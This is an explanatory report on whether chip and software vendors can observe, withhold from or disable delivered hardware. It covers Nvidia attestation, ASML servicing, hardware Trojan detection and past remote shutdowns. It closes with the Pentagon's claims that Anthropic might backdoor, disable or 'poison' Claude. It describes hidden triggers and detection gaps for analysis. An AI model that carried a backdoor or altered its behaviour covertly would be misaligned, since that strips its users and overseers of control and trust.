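A valid signature doesn't stop an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known security hole, since the vendor signed that version too. Chips guard against this with a minimum version number that can only go up. According to Nvidia's *Bootloader Ratcheting*, each program on the company's car chips carries a version number, and the chip goes into recovery mode if its boot code finds a number that is too low. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* gives a similar rule for Hopper servers in "Secure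 AI" configurations: Nvidia doesn't support downgrades from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

The same protection stops a server's owner from running its own GPU firmware or fixing a fault that Nvidia has decided to leave alone. The owner may also be unable to undo an update it regrets. Secure boot can't distinguish a good update from a harmful one if Nvidia has signed both.

### How remote attestation works

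Remote attestation gives people outside a machine a signed report of what is running on it, which secure boot does not. A hospital that rents GPUs from a cloud company may want that report before it sends patient records.

Nvidia prepares for this at the factory by fusing a private identity key into each GPU. Nertney writes that Nvidia keeps the matching public key and destroys every copy of the private key outside the chip. Customers have to take this on trust. When the hospital wants to check a GPU, the process has four steps.

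1. **Request.** The hospital's software sends the GPU a random number. The GPU has to include it in its answer, so nobody can substitute an old report.
2. **Report.** The GPU returns 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration. It signs them with an attestation key that it derives from its fused secret and its firmware.
3. **Certificates.** A chain of five certificates links the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifying software checks each signature in the chain and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
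4. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for that version of the driver and firmware. Nvidia generates these values when it builds the software, then signs and hosts them.

The GPU passes if everything matches. The hospital also needs a report from the server's main processor, because the GPU receives its data through that processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on a Blackwell system with Intel processors, the customer checks both reports together, and the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after its certificates pass. Nvidia's newer network cards and switches can produce similar reports, according to the company's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

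### Who decides what counts as genuine

Nvidia issues the identities, builds the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation server, so it can change a GPU's status without touching the GPU. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says a revoked driver or firmware version is "no longer usable", and the user has to switch to another. If Nvidia revokes a certificate in the GPU's own chain, the guide advises the user to stop using the device or software and get a replacement. Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the attestation result, according to its *GPU Claims*.

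These are instructions for people to follow, and they don't switch the chip off. A GPU with a revoked certificate would still train models for an operator that never requests a report from it. But a cloud company that sells confidential computing could no longer use that GPU for customers who require a valid certificate.

An operator who uses another company's verifier still depends on Nvidia. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks its own processors and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's issues no result. Intel also supports a local verifier, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. For sites with no outside connection, Nertney describes an offline check that relies on saved data and so may miss a recent revocation.

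Certificate expiry dates may create another dependence. In Intel's sample report, the GPU's certificate is valid until the year 9999, but the certificates behind the reference values expire in late 2027. After that, a verifier that rejects expired certificates would need new ones from Nvidia, even if nothing in the server had changed.

Attestation detects tampering by outsiders better than tampering by the vendor. If a thief stole Nvidia's firmware signing key and used it to sign altered firmware, the GPU might run the firmware, but its measurements wouldn't match Nvidia's reference values. If Nvidia itself built a harmful version, it could publish matching values and the GPU would pass attestation.

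A harmful version aimed at one customer would be riskier for Nvidia than one sent to every customer, because the reference values are public. *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a document from the internet standards body IETF, shows how anyone can list them. Operators could compare the values they receive, and a mismatch for the same version number would warn them of a special build. This comparison would not reveal a harmful function that every customer received.

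### Observing, withholding and altering

The technical access described so far gives four separate powers: observing a server, withholding something it needs, altering it with the operator's help, and altering it without that help.

Nvidia can observe servers after delivery, according to its own documents. Its Fleet Intelligence tool sends information about the condition of GPUs to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia says the program on the server only reads data and doesn't change the machine's configuration, and it has published the source code so that operators can check. Nvidia's attestation service also collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. An operator could stop both by blocking outgoing connections, but many foreign cloud companies would now break a condition of supply by doing so.

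The documents also show that a supplier can affect a delivered server by withholding something it needs. The clearest case is Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which requires a licence. According to Nvidia, a virtual machine without a licence runs normally for 20 minutes after it starts, and then programs that use CUDA slow down. After 24 hours, CUDA stops working. However, large training clusters rarely use this software.

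Withholding updates affects many more machines but takes effect slowly, because a GPU keeps working without them. In time, new AI software will need a driver that the operator can't get. Refusing repairs works faster in large clusters, where parts fail constantly.

Firmware updates routinely alter servers with the operator's help, but the operator usually can't read the code it is installing. The highlights of the July 2026 release for the DGX B200 describe the GPU changes in one line, as security updates, and refer to a further list of fixes. An operator can test a new version on a few machines first, but testing may miss a function that activates only on a certain date or command.

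Operators can also consent to updates in advance by setting their servers to install new drivers automatically. A harmful driver could then spread before anyone at the operator had decided to accept it. The operator could still turn automatic updates off, so this power lasts only while the operator trusts the vendor.

No documentation shows that Nvidia can alter a GPU without the operator's help. Its published update procedures all require someone with access to the server. Chinese officials have alleged that there is a hidden way to bypass the operator, but Nvidia denies this.

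Cloud companies, however, have this power over their own customers. Normally, an administrator of the host machine can read and change a GPU's control registers and memory. Nvidia's confidential computing mode blocks most of that access. To test it, Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in an H100's main register space. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, and Nvidia hasn't published what each of those registers does. The team also found weaknesses in how data moves between the main processor and the GPU, and reported them to Nvidia. Even if the mode worked perfectly, the cloud company could disconnect the customer's network or cut the GPU's power. Nertney states that the mode isn't meant to prevent such interruptions.

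An intruder or contractor with a login to the management controller but no signing key could turn servers off, change their settings or install any signed firmware version the chip still accepts. To run their own GPU firmware, they would have to find a flaw in the checks. Someone who stole the signing key would still need access to the servers. A government with authority over Nvidia might get both the signature and the access by ordering the company to sign a harmful version and waiting for operators to install it as a normal update. There is no public evidence that this has happened with AI chips.

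### Could ASML switch off the machines in Taiwan?

The best-known claim about a remote shutdown in the chip industry concerns the machines that make chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. The Bangkok Post carried the story as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that when Dutch officials asked ASML about this, the company reassured them that it could disable the machines. Others said ASML regularly services and updates the machines and could force a shutdown through the same arrangements.

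ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Other outlets repeated the claim, but this didn't always add independent evidence. For example, the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* is a republished Bloomberg report. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, had already told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable". He could have meant a remote shutdown, but a factory that lost its foreign supplies and engineers would also stop.

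There is better evidence that ASML can observe the machines, because the company has said so itself. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's managers that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied it, and Washington produced no public evidence. Gerstl's *ASML Reportedly Delivers Chip Machinery to China* describes a document that the company circulated in its defence. According to the document, 314 EUV machines are in operation and 26 are out of service, none of them in China, and ASML can automatically detect interruptions, unusual behaviour and lost connections. ASML had an interest in making its oversight sound complete, but its customers could have contradicted a false description of their own machines.

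The power to withhold parts and servicing is stronger still. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, which ASML cited as a reason nobody could run one without its knowledge (DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026)). Bloomberg's sources said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves under joint service contracts, but they still depend on ASML for parts and harder repairs.

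ASML also alters the machines with its customers' help whenever its engineers repair, calibrate or update them. Anonymous sources are the basis only for the claim that ASML can shut the machines down against a customer's will. An occupying army might block a remote shutdown command by first cutting the machines' outside connections. The machines would then work for a while, but the army would have no supply of parts.

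A GPU, by contrast, can run for years without a visit from Nvidia. ASML therefore has much more power over a factory than Nvidia has over a data centre, whether or not the remote shutdown exists.

### Servicing machines in China

ASML says China has no EUV machines, but the country has about 343 of the company's immersion DUV machines, the best of the previous generation, according to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). An early version of the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would have tried to cut off servicing of these machines at certain Chinese factories by having Washington press its allies to require licences for the work and then refuse them. Huxiu reports that the bill defined servicing to include repairs, remote support, software and firmware updates, calibration, training and help with adjusting the production process.

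The Dutch government objected before the softened version appeared in the defence bill, calling the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Huxiu cites a Bank of America estimate that a complete ban on sales and servicing would reduce ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating profit by 16–17%.

Supporters and critics of the MATCH Act disagree about how long the machines would last without their makers' support. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* presents the supporters' case that the machines would break down and never restart. It also presents the main objection, that Chinese engineers could learn to maintain them and Chinese suppliers could eventually make the parts. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, agrees with the critics and warns that a ban would push China to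 build its own service industry, after which ASML would lose its influence for good. He has a commercial reason to argue this, but ASML also knows better than any outsider which repairs its customers could manage.

ASML has offices across China, so a Chinese factory could try to hire people there who know the machines. Precision optics and other specialised parts would probably be much harder to replace. A factory could strip some of its machines for parts to keep the others running, which would reduce its output gradually instead of stopping it at once.

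## Do AI chips contain a hidden off switch, and could a buyer find one?

Nvidia's manuals describe no way to shut down a GPU without the operator's help, but a company that had built a secret off switch would leave it out of its manuals. China's internet regulator has more or less accused Nvidia of building one. Nobody has published proof that such a switch exists, and an ordinary buyer has no reliable way to show that it doesn't.

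### China's accusation and Nvidia's denial

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, about two weeks after the US government let the company resume selling the chip to China. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and provide supporting documents (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature".

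The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster had introduced in May. The bill had not become law, and it would require location checks but not kill switches, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* points out.

The regulator didn't name the experts, and the German technology site heise, in *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, knew of no confirmation that the technology existed. The regulator may have had in mind researchers who openly propose building off switches into AI chips, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) did two months later. If anything, a proposal to add a switch to future chips suggests that current chips don't have one.

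Translation has added to the confusion. In heise's version, the technology is "mature", which might only mean that Nvidia would know how to build it. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted a news report with stronger wording, in which the experts had revealed that the chips "have location tracking" (Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*), which is a claim about the chips on sale.

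Nvidia denied the accusation at once and published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a few days later. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote there that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a hardwired switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He praised independent validation in general, but the reply includes no test report or design file that an outsider could check.

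The denial is still some evidence. If it were false, shareholders and customers could sue Nvidia, which is a listed company, and foreign buyers would have good reason to leave. But a company acting under a secret government order might have to issue the same denial. Reber was also writing about controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, so the denial might not cover a signed firmware update that stopped a GPU if the operator had agreed to install it.

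### What has come out since

Chinese officials acted on their suspicion without publishing evidence for it. By 12 August 2025 they had sent notices to various companies discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV repeated the claim that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. On 22 August Jensen Huang said that China had asked about backdoors and that Nvidia had made it very clear the H20 had none, as 德正 (2025) reported for Deutsche Welle.

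In the sixteen months since the summons, the regulator has published no test result, circuit or code to support the accusation. Beijing also had a commercial motive, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Its suspicion could still be sincere, because a government that really feared a switch would also start by keeping the chips out of its own offices.

In November 2026 Foster, the bill's co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately admitted to him that the company could install location tracking in its AI chips. *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (קאהאן, 2026) relays the remark from MIT Technology Review and contrasts it with the position of the American chip industry's trade association, which had called the bill's requirements unworkable in March. If Foster reported it accurately, the admission concerns a function Nvidia could add and doesn't reveal one already in the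 chips.

Independent security researchers have neither confirmed the accusation nor ruled it out. Schneier repeated it without saying whether he believed it. The closest published examination is Gu and colleagues' study of the H100, and the H20 is a slimmed-down version of that chip. Some of the H100's registers have no published purpose, but that is normal in a commercial chip, and the team did not report finding a switch.

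### Where a switch could sit

Security researchers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. A hidden off switch of this kind needs a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, which does the damage. The payload can be very small, since a circuit that holds one reset signal in the wrong state could stop a whole chip.

A chip's designer could put a Trojan in the original design, or someone at the foundry could add one before production. A vendor could more easily hide an off switch in firmware, because it would take only a few lines of code and the chip accepts code the vendor has signed. Using the management controller would be easier still, since it can already cut the power remotely. But many H20s sit in servers that Chinese companies build, so the main controller's software often comes from a Chinese supplier, and the operator can disconnect that controller.

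If the trigger is a remote command, it needs a path to the GPU, and an operator that records all traffic might notice messages it can't explain. A data centre with no outside connection blocks such commands.

Isolation does nothing against a timer. A counter of 57 bits that advances a billion times a second takes

2⁵⁷ ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 144 million seconds,

or about 4.6 years, to reach its limit. It would occupy a minute part of a chip with 80 billion transistors. A simple counter would start again from zero whenever the chip lost power, so its designer would have to save the count in permanent memory or use firmware that reads the date from the server. A trigger could also arrive inside something the operator carries into the isolated site itself, such as a new driver.

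If a chip needed regular permission to keep running, that requirement would be hard to hide, because operators of every isolated data centre would discover it as soon as the first permission ran out.

Each way of inspecting a server covers only some of these possibilities.

| Inspection | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recording network traffic | Unexplained messages to or from the server | Timers, and triggers inside legitimate files |
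| Studying firmware files | Suspicious code in the driver, controller or GPU firmware | Encrypted code, code fixed inside the chip, and the circuit itself |
| Running test programs | A function that the tests happen to trigger | A function with a rare trigger |
| Measuring power use or radio emissions | Unusual activity, or a chip that differs from others | A dormant function that every chip contains |
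| Photographing the circuit | Parts that differ from the design | A function in the original design, and anything in firmware |

### Comparing a chip with its design

Photographing the circuit is the most thorough of these methods, and a 2023 study, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, gives the best measure of how well it works. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the method on four chips from successive manufacturing generations. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the finished chips and the design files.

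Because they couldn't add Trojans to existing chips, Moos altered the design files so that each chip differed from its file in ten places, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. His colleagues then had to find the differences without knowing where they were or what they looked like. They milled and etched away the back of each chip to expose the layer of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that each perform one logical operation. They photographed this layer with an electron microscope, lined up the pictures with the design file and had software flag any cell that didn't match.

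| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust and debris. The three changes they missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which was the most advanced of the four but still several generations behind an H20.

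An AI chip is also far larger. The microscope took about 36 hours to photograph 0.962 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip. The main die of Nvidia's Hopper generation, to which the H20 belongs, measures 814 square millimetres. At the same rate, one microscope would need

814 ÷ 0.962 × 36 ≈ 30,500 hours,

or about three and a half years, and the software would raise roughly 300,000 false alarms for people to check. The H20's smaller features would need sharper pictures and therefore more time. A government could still afford this. Ten microscopes would bring the time down to about four months, and one chip might be enough, since a switch meant to disable a whole data centre would have to be in most of the chips.

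Puschner and his colleagues hoped that better pictures and software would catch what they had missed. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same pictures by comparing the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections inside each cell, and caught all 40 changes. But the method can't tell apart cells with different functions if their vias are in exactly the same places. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, including an inverter, which flips a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one pair each. Removing noise from the pictures doesn't help distinguish these cells, and the team expects the problem to get worse in newer generations of chips.

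They also showed that an attacker could make a small open processor at 28 nanometres treat every program as if it had the highest privileges by swapping two cells in its layout. The team didn't manufacture the altered chip. They found that a designer could avoid all the indistinguishable cells in the 28-nanometre generation by using 0.013% more area, but only the designer can use this defence.

Both studies assume that the designer is honest and the attacker works at the factory or tampers with the design files on their way there. But Nvidia is accused as the designer. If it had put a switch in the H20's design, the finished chip would match the design file, and comparing the two would not reveal the switch.

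### Buying without the design files

*COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) explains that most methods of finding hardware Trojans need a chip known to be clean, access to the design, or test features that the designer built in. The buyer of an off-the-shelf chip usually has none of these. A Chinese cloud company, for example, doesn't have Nvidia's design files.

A buyer could photograph the chip and try to reconstruct the circuit from the pictures. It would then have to work out what billions of transistors do and decide which functions are legitimate. A GPU has many circuits for managing power, limiting temperature and shutting down after a fault. A malicious switch could share most of its parts with one of these, and the pictures wouldn't show what the designer intended.

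Software can't yet reliably find malicious circuits hidden in a chip, even with a complete list of the chip's components and connections. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes adding Trojan-like patterns to circuit descriptions of realistic size, where leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them.

The buyer might try to trigger the switch instead, but guessing has practically no chance of finding a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to go through them all. Hasan and colleagues instead look for events that rarely happen inside an openly published processor, since an attacker is likely to use a rare event as a trigger. They then have a language model write programs that cause those events. On two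 other small processors, the programs caused more than 80% of the rarest events. Nobody has published an open design of a modern Nvidia GPU to study in this way, and a GPU is vastly more complicated.

Measuring a working chip from outside requires the least help from the vendor. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes comparing chips' power measurements to find outliers. This can detect a counterfeit or a chip altered in transit, but not a function that Nvidia built into every chip. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a method that needs no clean chip for comparison because it looks for unusual electromagnetic signals when a Trojan activates, though the tester has to be measuring at that moment.

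A Chinese buyer could also compare an H20 with an H100 that Nvidia sold elsewhere. That might reveal a switch meant only for China, provided the buyer could tell it apart from the changes Nvidia made to reduce the chip's performance. To avoid this, Nvidia would have to put the switch in its American customers' chips too. Many more skilled people would then have a reason to look for it, and an enemy who learned the trigger could use it to shut down chips in American data centres. This is one of the better reasons to doubt that the circuit contains a switch, though it is less persuasive for firmware, which a vendor can change after the sale.

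### What finding nothing would prove

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that its chips contain a hidden switch, and its tests would find one in every ten such switches. If the tests find nothing, the chance is still

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90) ≈ 9.1%.

The buyer has paid for the tests and learned almost nothing. If the tests would find nine switches in ten, the same clean result would lower the chance of a hidden switch to about 1.1%. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows how good the tests are. The Bochum study detected 37 of 40 changes, but those changes were at random positions. Someone hiding a switch would choose the cells that are hardest to tell apart.

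Finding something would be much stronger evidence, especially if other laboratories could repeat the result on chips they had bought themselves. China has the laboratories and the H20s to attempt this. Its silence favours Nvidia only slightly, because an intelligence service that found a foreign switch might keep quiet and work out how to block it.

### Crypto AG

Governments have sold each other sabotaged equipment before. The Swiss company Crypto AG made cipher machines for diplomats, armies and spies. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had it sell many governments machines with weakened encryption, so that American and German codebreakers could read those governments' messages. More than 120 countries bought the company's products over the decades. The BND left the partnership in 1993 and the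 CIA in 2018. The public learned the full story only in February 2020, when the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported it from the agencies' internal histories.

Some customers had been suspicious much earlier. Argentina complained after the Falklands War of 1982, but a company representative persuaded its officials that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying. In 1992, Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing about the scheme, and held him for nine months. Several of the company's own engineers noticed that the encryption was weaker than it should have been, but managers kept them from fixing it. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company from the start, so they never became customers.

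The case proves that a state can corrupt a trusted supplier and that government buyers can fail to confirm this for decades, so it is wrong to dismiss China's suspicion as absurd. But although the case shows what intelligence agencies are willing to do, it is not evidence of what is in an H20.

The sabotage also differed from a kill switch because the weakness lay in the mathematics of the encryption. The agencies only had to intercept messages and never needed to send a command to the machine, so they could exploit the weakness every day without the customer noticing. If someone shut down thousands of GPUs at once, the victims would know within minutes, and every other foreign customer would start looking for the same function. A kill switch is therefore of little use for spying. Its owner would probably save it for a war or a severe crisis, so a buyer can learn very little from years of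 normal operation about whether it is there.

### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip was an open attempt to give a government access. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen in. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data. Officials who had both parts of the chip's key could use that data to recover the key to that conversation.

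The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, to stop users from sending a false block. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. With 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible checksums, this took about 42 minutes on average on the hardware he tested. The user then had strong encryption that the government could not open. Few people bought Clipper telephones in any case, and the scheme had ended by 1996.

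NVIDIA cites Clipper as proof that built-in backdoors create weaknesses for attackers and destroy customers' trust. The claim about trust is well founded, but Blaze's discovery doesn't fit the claim about attackers well. His method let the telephone's owner escape the government's control, rather than letting criminals listen to other people's calls. This suggests that a switch in an AI chip might fail because the operator, who has the hardware and plenty of time, finds a way around it.

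Clipper can't show whether AI chips contain a secret off switch, because the government announced Clipper's backdoor from the beginning. But its failure gives vendors a reason not to build a switch, and gives a government that wants one a reason to keep it secret. AI chips with a known switch may not fail commercially as Clipper did. People who disliked Clipper could encrypt their messages with other products or keep using ordinary telephones, while a company that wants to train a large model has few alternatives to Nvidia.

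## What happened when deployed systems were altered or shut off from afar?

Nobody has documented a case in which an outsider disabled a working AI chip against its operator's will. Tractors, office software and ordinary computers have been disabled from outside, sometimes deliberately by the supplier and sometimes by spies or a programming error. How relevant these cases are to AI chips depends largely on how the command or update reached the machine.

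### Stolen tractors in Ukraine

In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some of the machines 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, where the combine harvesters wouldn't start because somebody had locked them remotely, according to DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022). The machines' GPS also showed where they had gone.

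Most of the story comes from one unnamed Ukrainian businessman who spoke to CNN, although the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad confirmed that its own stolen machines were locked remotely. It is less clear who locked the rest. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits the dealership, while The Drive notes that the reports it had seen didn't identify who was responsible. The thieves could still sell the machines for parts, and some experts thought hackers could unlock them. American farmers already use pirated Ukrainian copies of John Deere's software to get around the company's limits on repairs.

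The lock worked because the manufacturers build these machines to receive wireless commands, and the thieves apparently left the connection in place. A data-centre GPU has no radio, so any command has to come through the operator's own network, where a smuggler with ordinary technical skills could probably block it.

### Microsoft and sanctioned customers

Microsoft stopped providing services to the Indian company Nayara Energy four days after the European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, according to Reuters' sources, cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara, which is partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, has about 8% of India's oil-refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global.

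Nayara lost its email and complained that Microsoft was also blocking its access to its own data and to tools for which it had "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It turned to the Indian provider Rediff and sued Microsoft in Delhi. By 30 July, about eight days after the cutoff, Microsoft had restored everything, just before the court was due to hear the case (Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025)). Microsoft said it was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the EU, Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) reports. It isn't clear whether the lawsuit or those talks led Microsoft to restore the services.

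Nayara's refinery cut production in the same period. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, so it doesn't measure the harm Microsoft did.

A similar story about the International Criminal Court is less certain. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to the Swiss provider Proton. Microsoft acknowledged a "disconnection" of the sanctioned official but said it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never stopped serving the court itself. Neither side has publicly explained who closed the account, so the case shows at most that sanctions led to one official losing his email account.

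Microsoft could cut off Nayara's email and data without access to Nayara's computers, because both were stored on Microsoft's own. A company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider is in the same position and could lose access just as quickly. A company that owns its GPUs would still be able to run them, and would lose only the vendor's support and online services.

### SolarWinds

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020 intruders used Orion's updates to get into US government agencies. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

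1. **Getting into the factory.** The intruders entered SolarWinds' network by September 2019 and put a program on the server that turns Orion's source code into finished software. Each time the server built Orion, their program briefly swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor.
2. **Signature.** SolarWinds signed the finished software as usual, so the intruders never had to steal its signing key.
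3. **Delivery.** From March 2020 customers downloaded the update through the normal channel. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 of them installed it.
4. **Selection.** The backdoor stayed quiet for up to two weeks and then contacted a server that the intruders controlled. They picked out the victims they wanted, which the White House put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

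The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor while investigating a break-in to its own network, and published its findings on 13 December 2020, almost nine months after the first infected updates. The US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies that same day to disconnect Orion. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy then took over the internet address the backdoor used and made it return an answer that made the backdoor shut down. This remotely disabled software on other people's machines, in this case to their benefit. It couldn't remove other tools the intruders had already installed, and the clean-up took months.

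Of these cases, SolarWinds probably applies best to AI chips. Firmware altered during Nvidia's build would have a valid signature, and it might pass remote attestation too, since the reference values come from the same build. The intruders would still need a way to send commands. CISA later agreed that a firewall blocking Orion's outgoing connections would have neutralised the backdoor. The same precaution would protect an AI server from a similar backdoor, but not from firmware set to act on a timer.

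### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file of new detection rules. The rules referred to 21 pieces of input, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

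CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, or an average of

8,500,000 ÷ 78 ≈ 109,000 a minute.

The affected computers made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

The computers took much longer to repair than to crash. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected file, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike said more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online after six days and about 99% after ten.

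GPU firmware spreads far more slowly than the CrowdStrike update did, because each operator installs it separately, so the first operators to install a bad version could warn the others. Bad firmware may also be easier to repair, because the management controller can replace it even when the main system won't start. Drivers and monitoring programs that update automatically are closer to the CrowdStrike case, particularly if one cloud company runs the same version on its whole fleet.

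| Case | Who caused it | What it affected | Time to effect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractors, 2022 | Dealer or manufacturers, on purpose | Up to 27 machines | Before the thieves tried to start them | No recovery reported |
| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft, on purpose | One company's email, data and tools | 4 days after the sanctions | About 8 days |
| Criminal Court, 2025 | Disputed | One official's email | Not public | He changed provider |
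| SolarWinds, 2020 | Spies inside the supplier | Up to 18,000 customers, about 109 of them singled out | Up to 2 weeks after installation | Almost 9 months to discover, then months to clean up |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | CrowdStrike, by mistake | 8.5 million computers | Minutes | Hours to more than 10 days |

### Why the Pentagon called Claude a supply-chain risk

Microsoft and CrowdStrike had disrupted their customers. In 2026 two American courts considered a supplier that might be capable of sabotage but had not committed any. The case is about an AI model, but much of the argument would apply to a chip.

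US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model developed by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and another agency suspended it on a shared government AI platform. This was a remote cutoff too, but the customer carried it out. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its own systems, so a model used through a website is evidently much easier to withdraw than one built into other software.

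Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company, set out the reasoning in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

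Anthropic replied that it had no backdoor or kill switch. It supplies a finished model, which the Pentagon or a contractor runs. According to its evidence, the company can't see what military users type, alter the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself, and a new version completely replaces the old one after the Pentagon and the cloud providers have tested it. The ban on the two military uses was a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

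The government did not rebut this evidence, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in new versions of the model, and government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.

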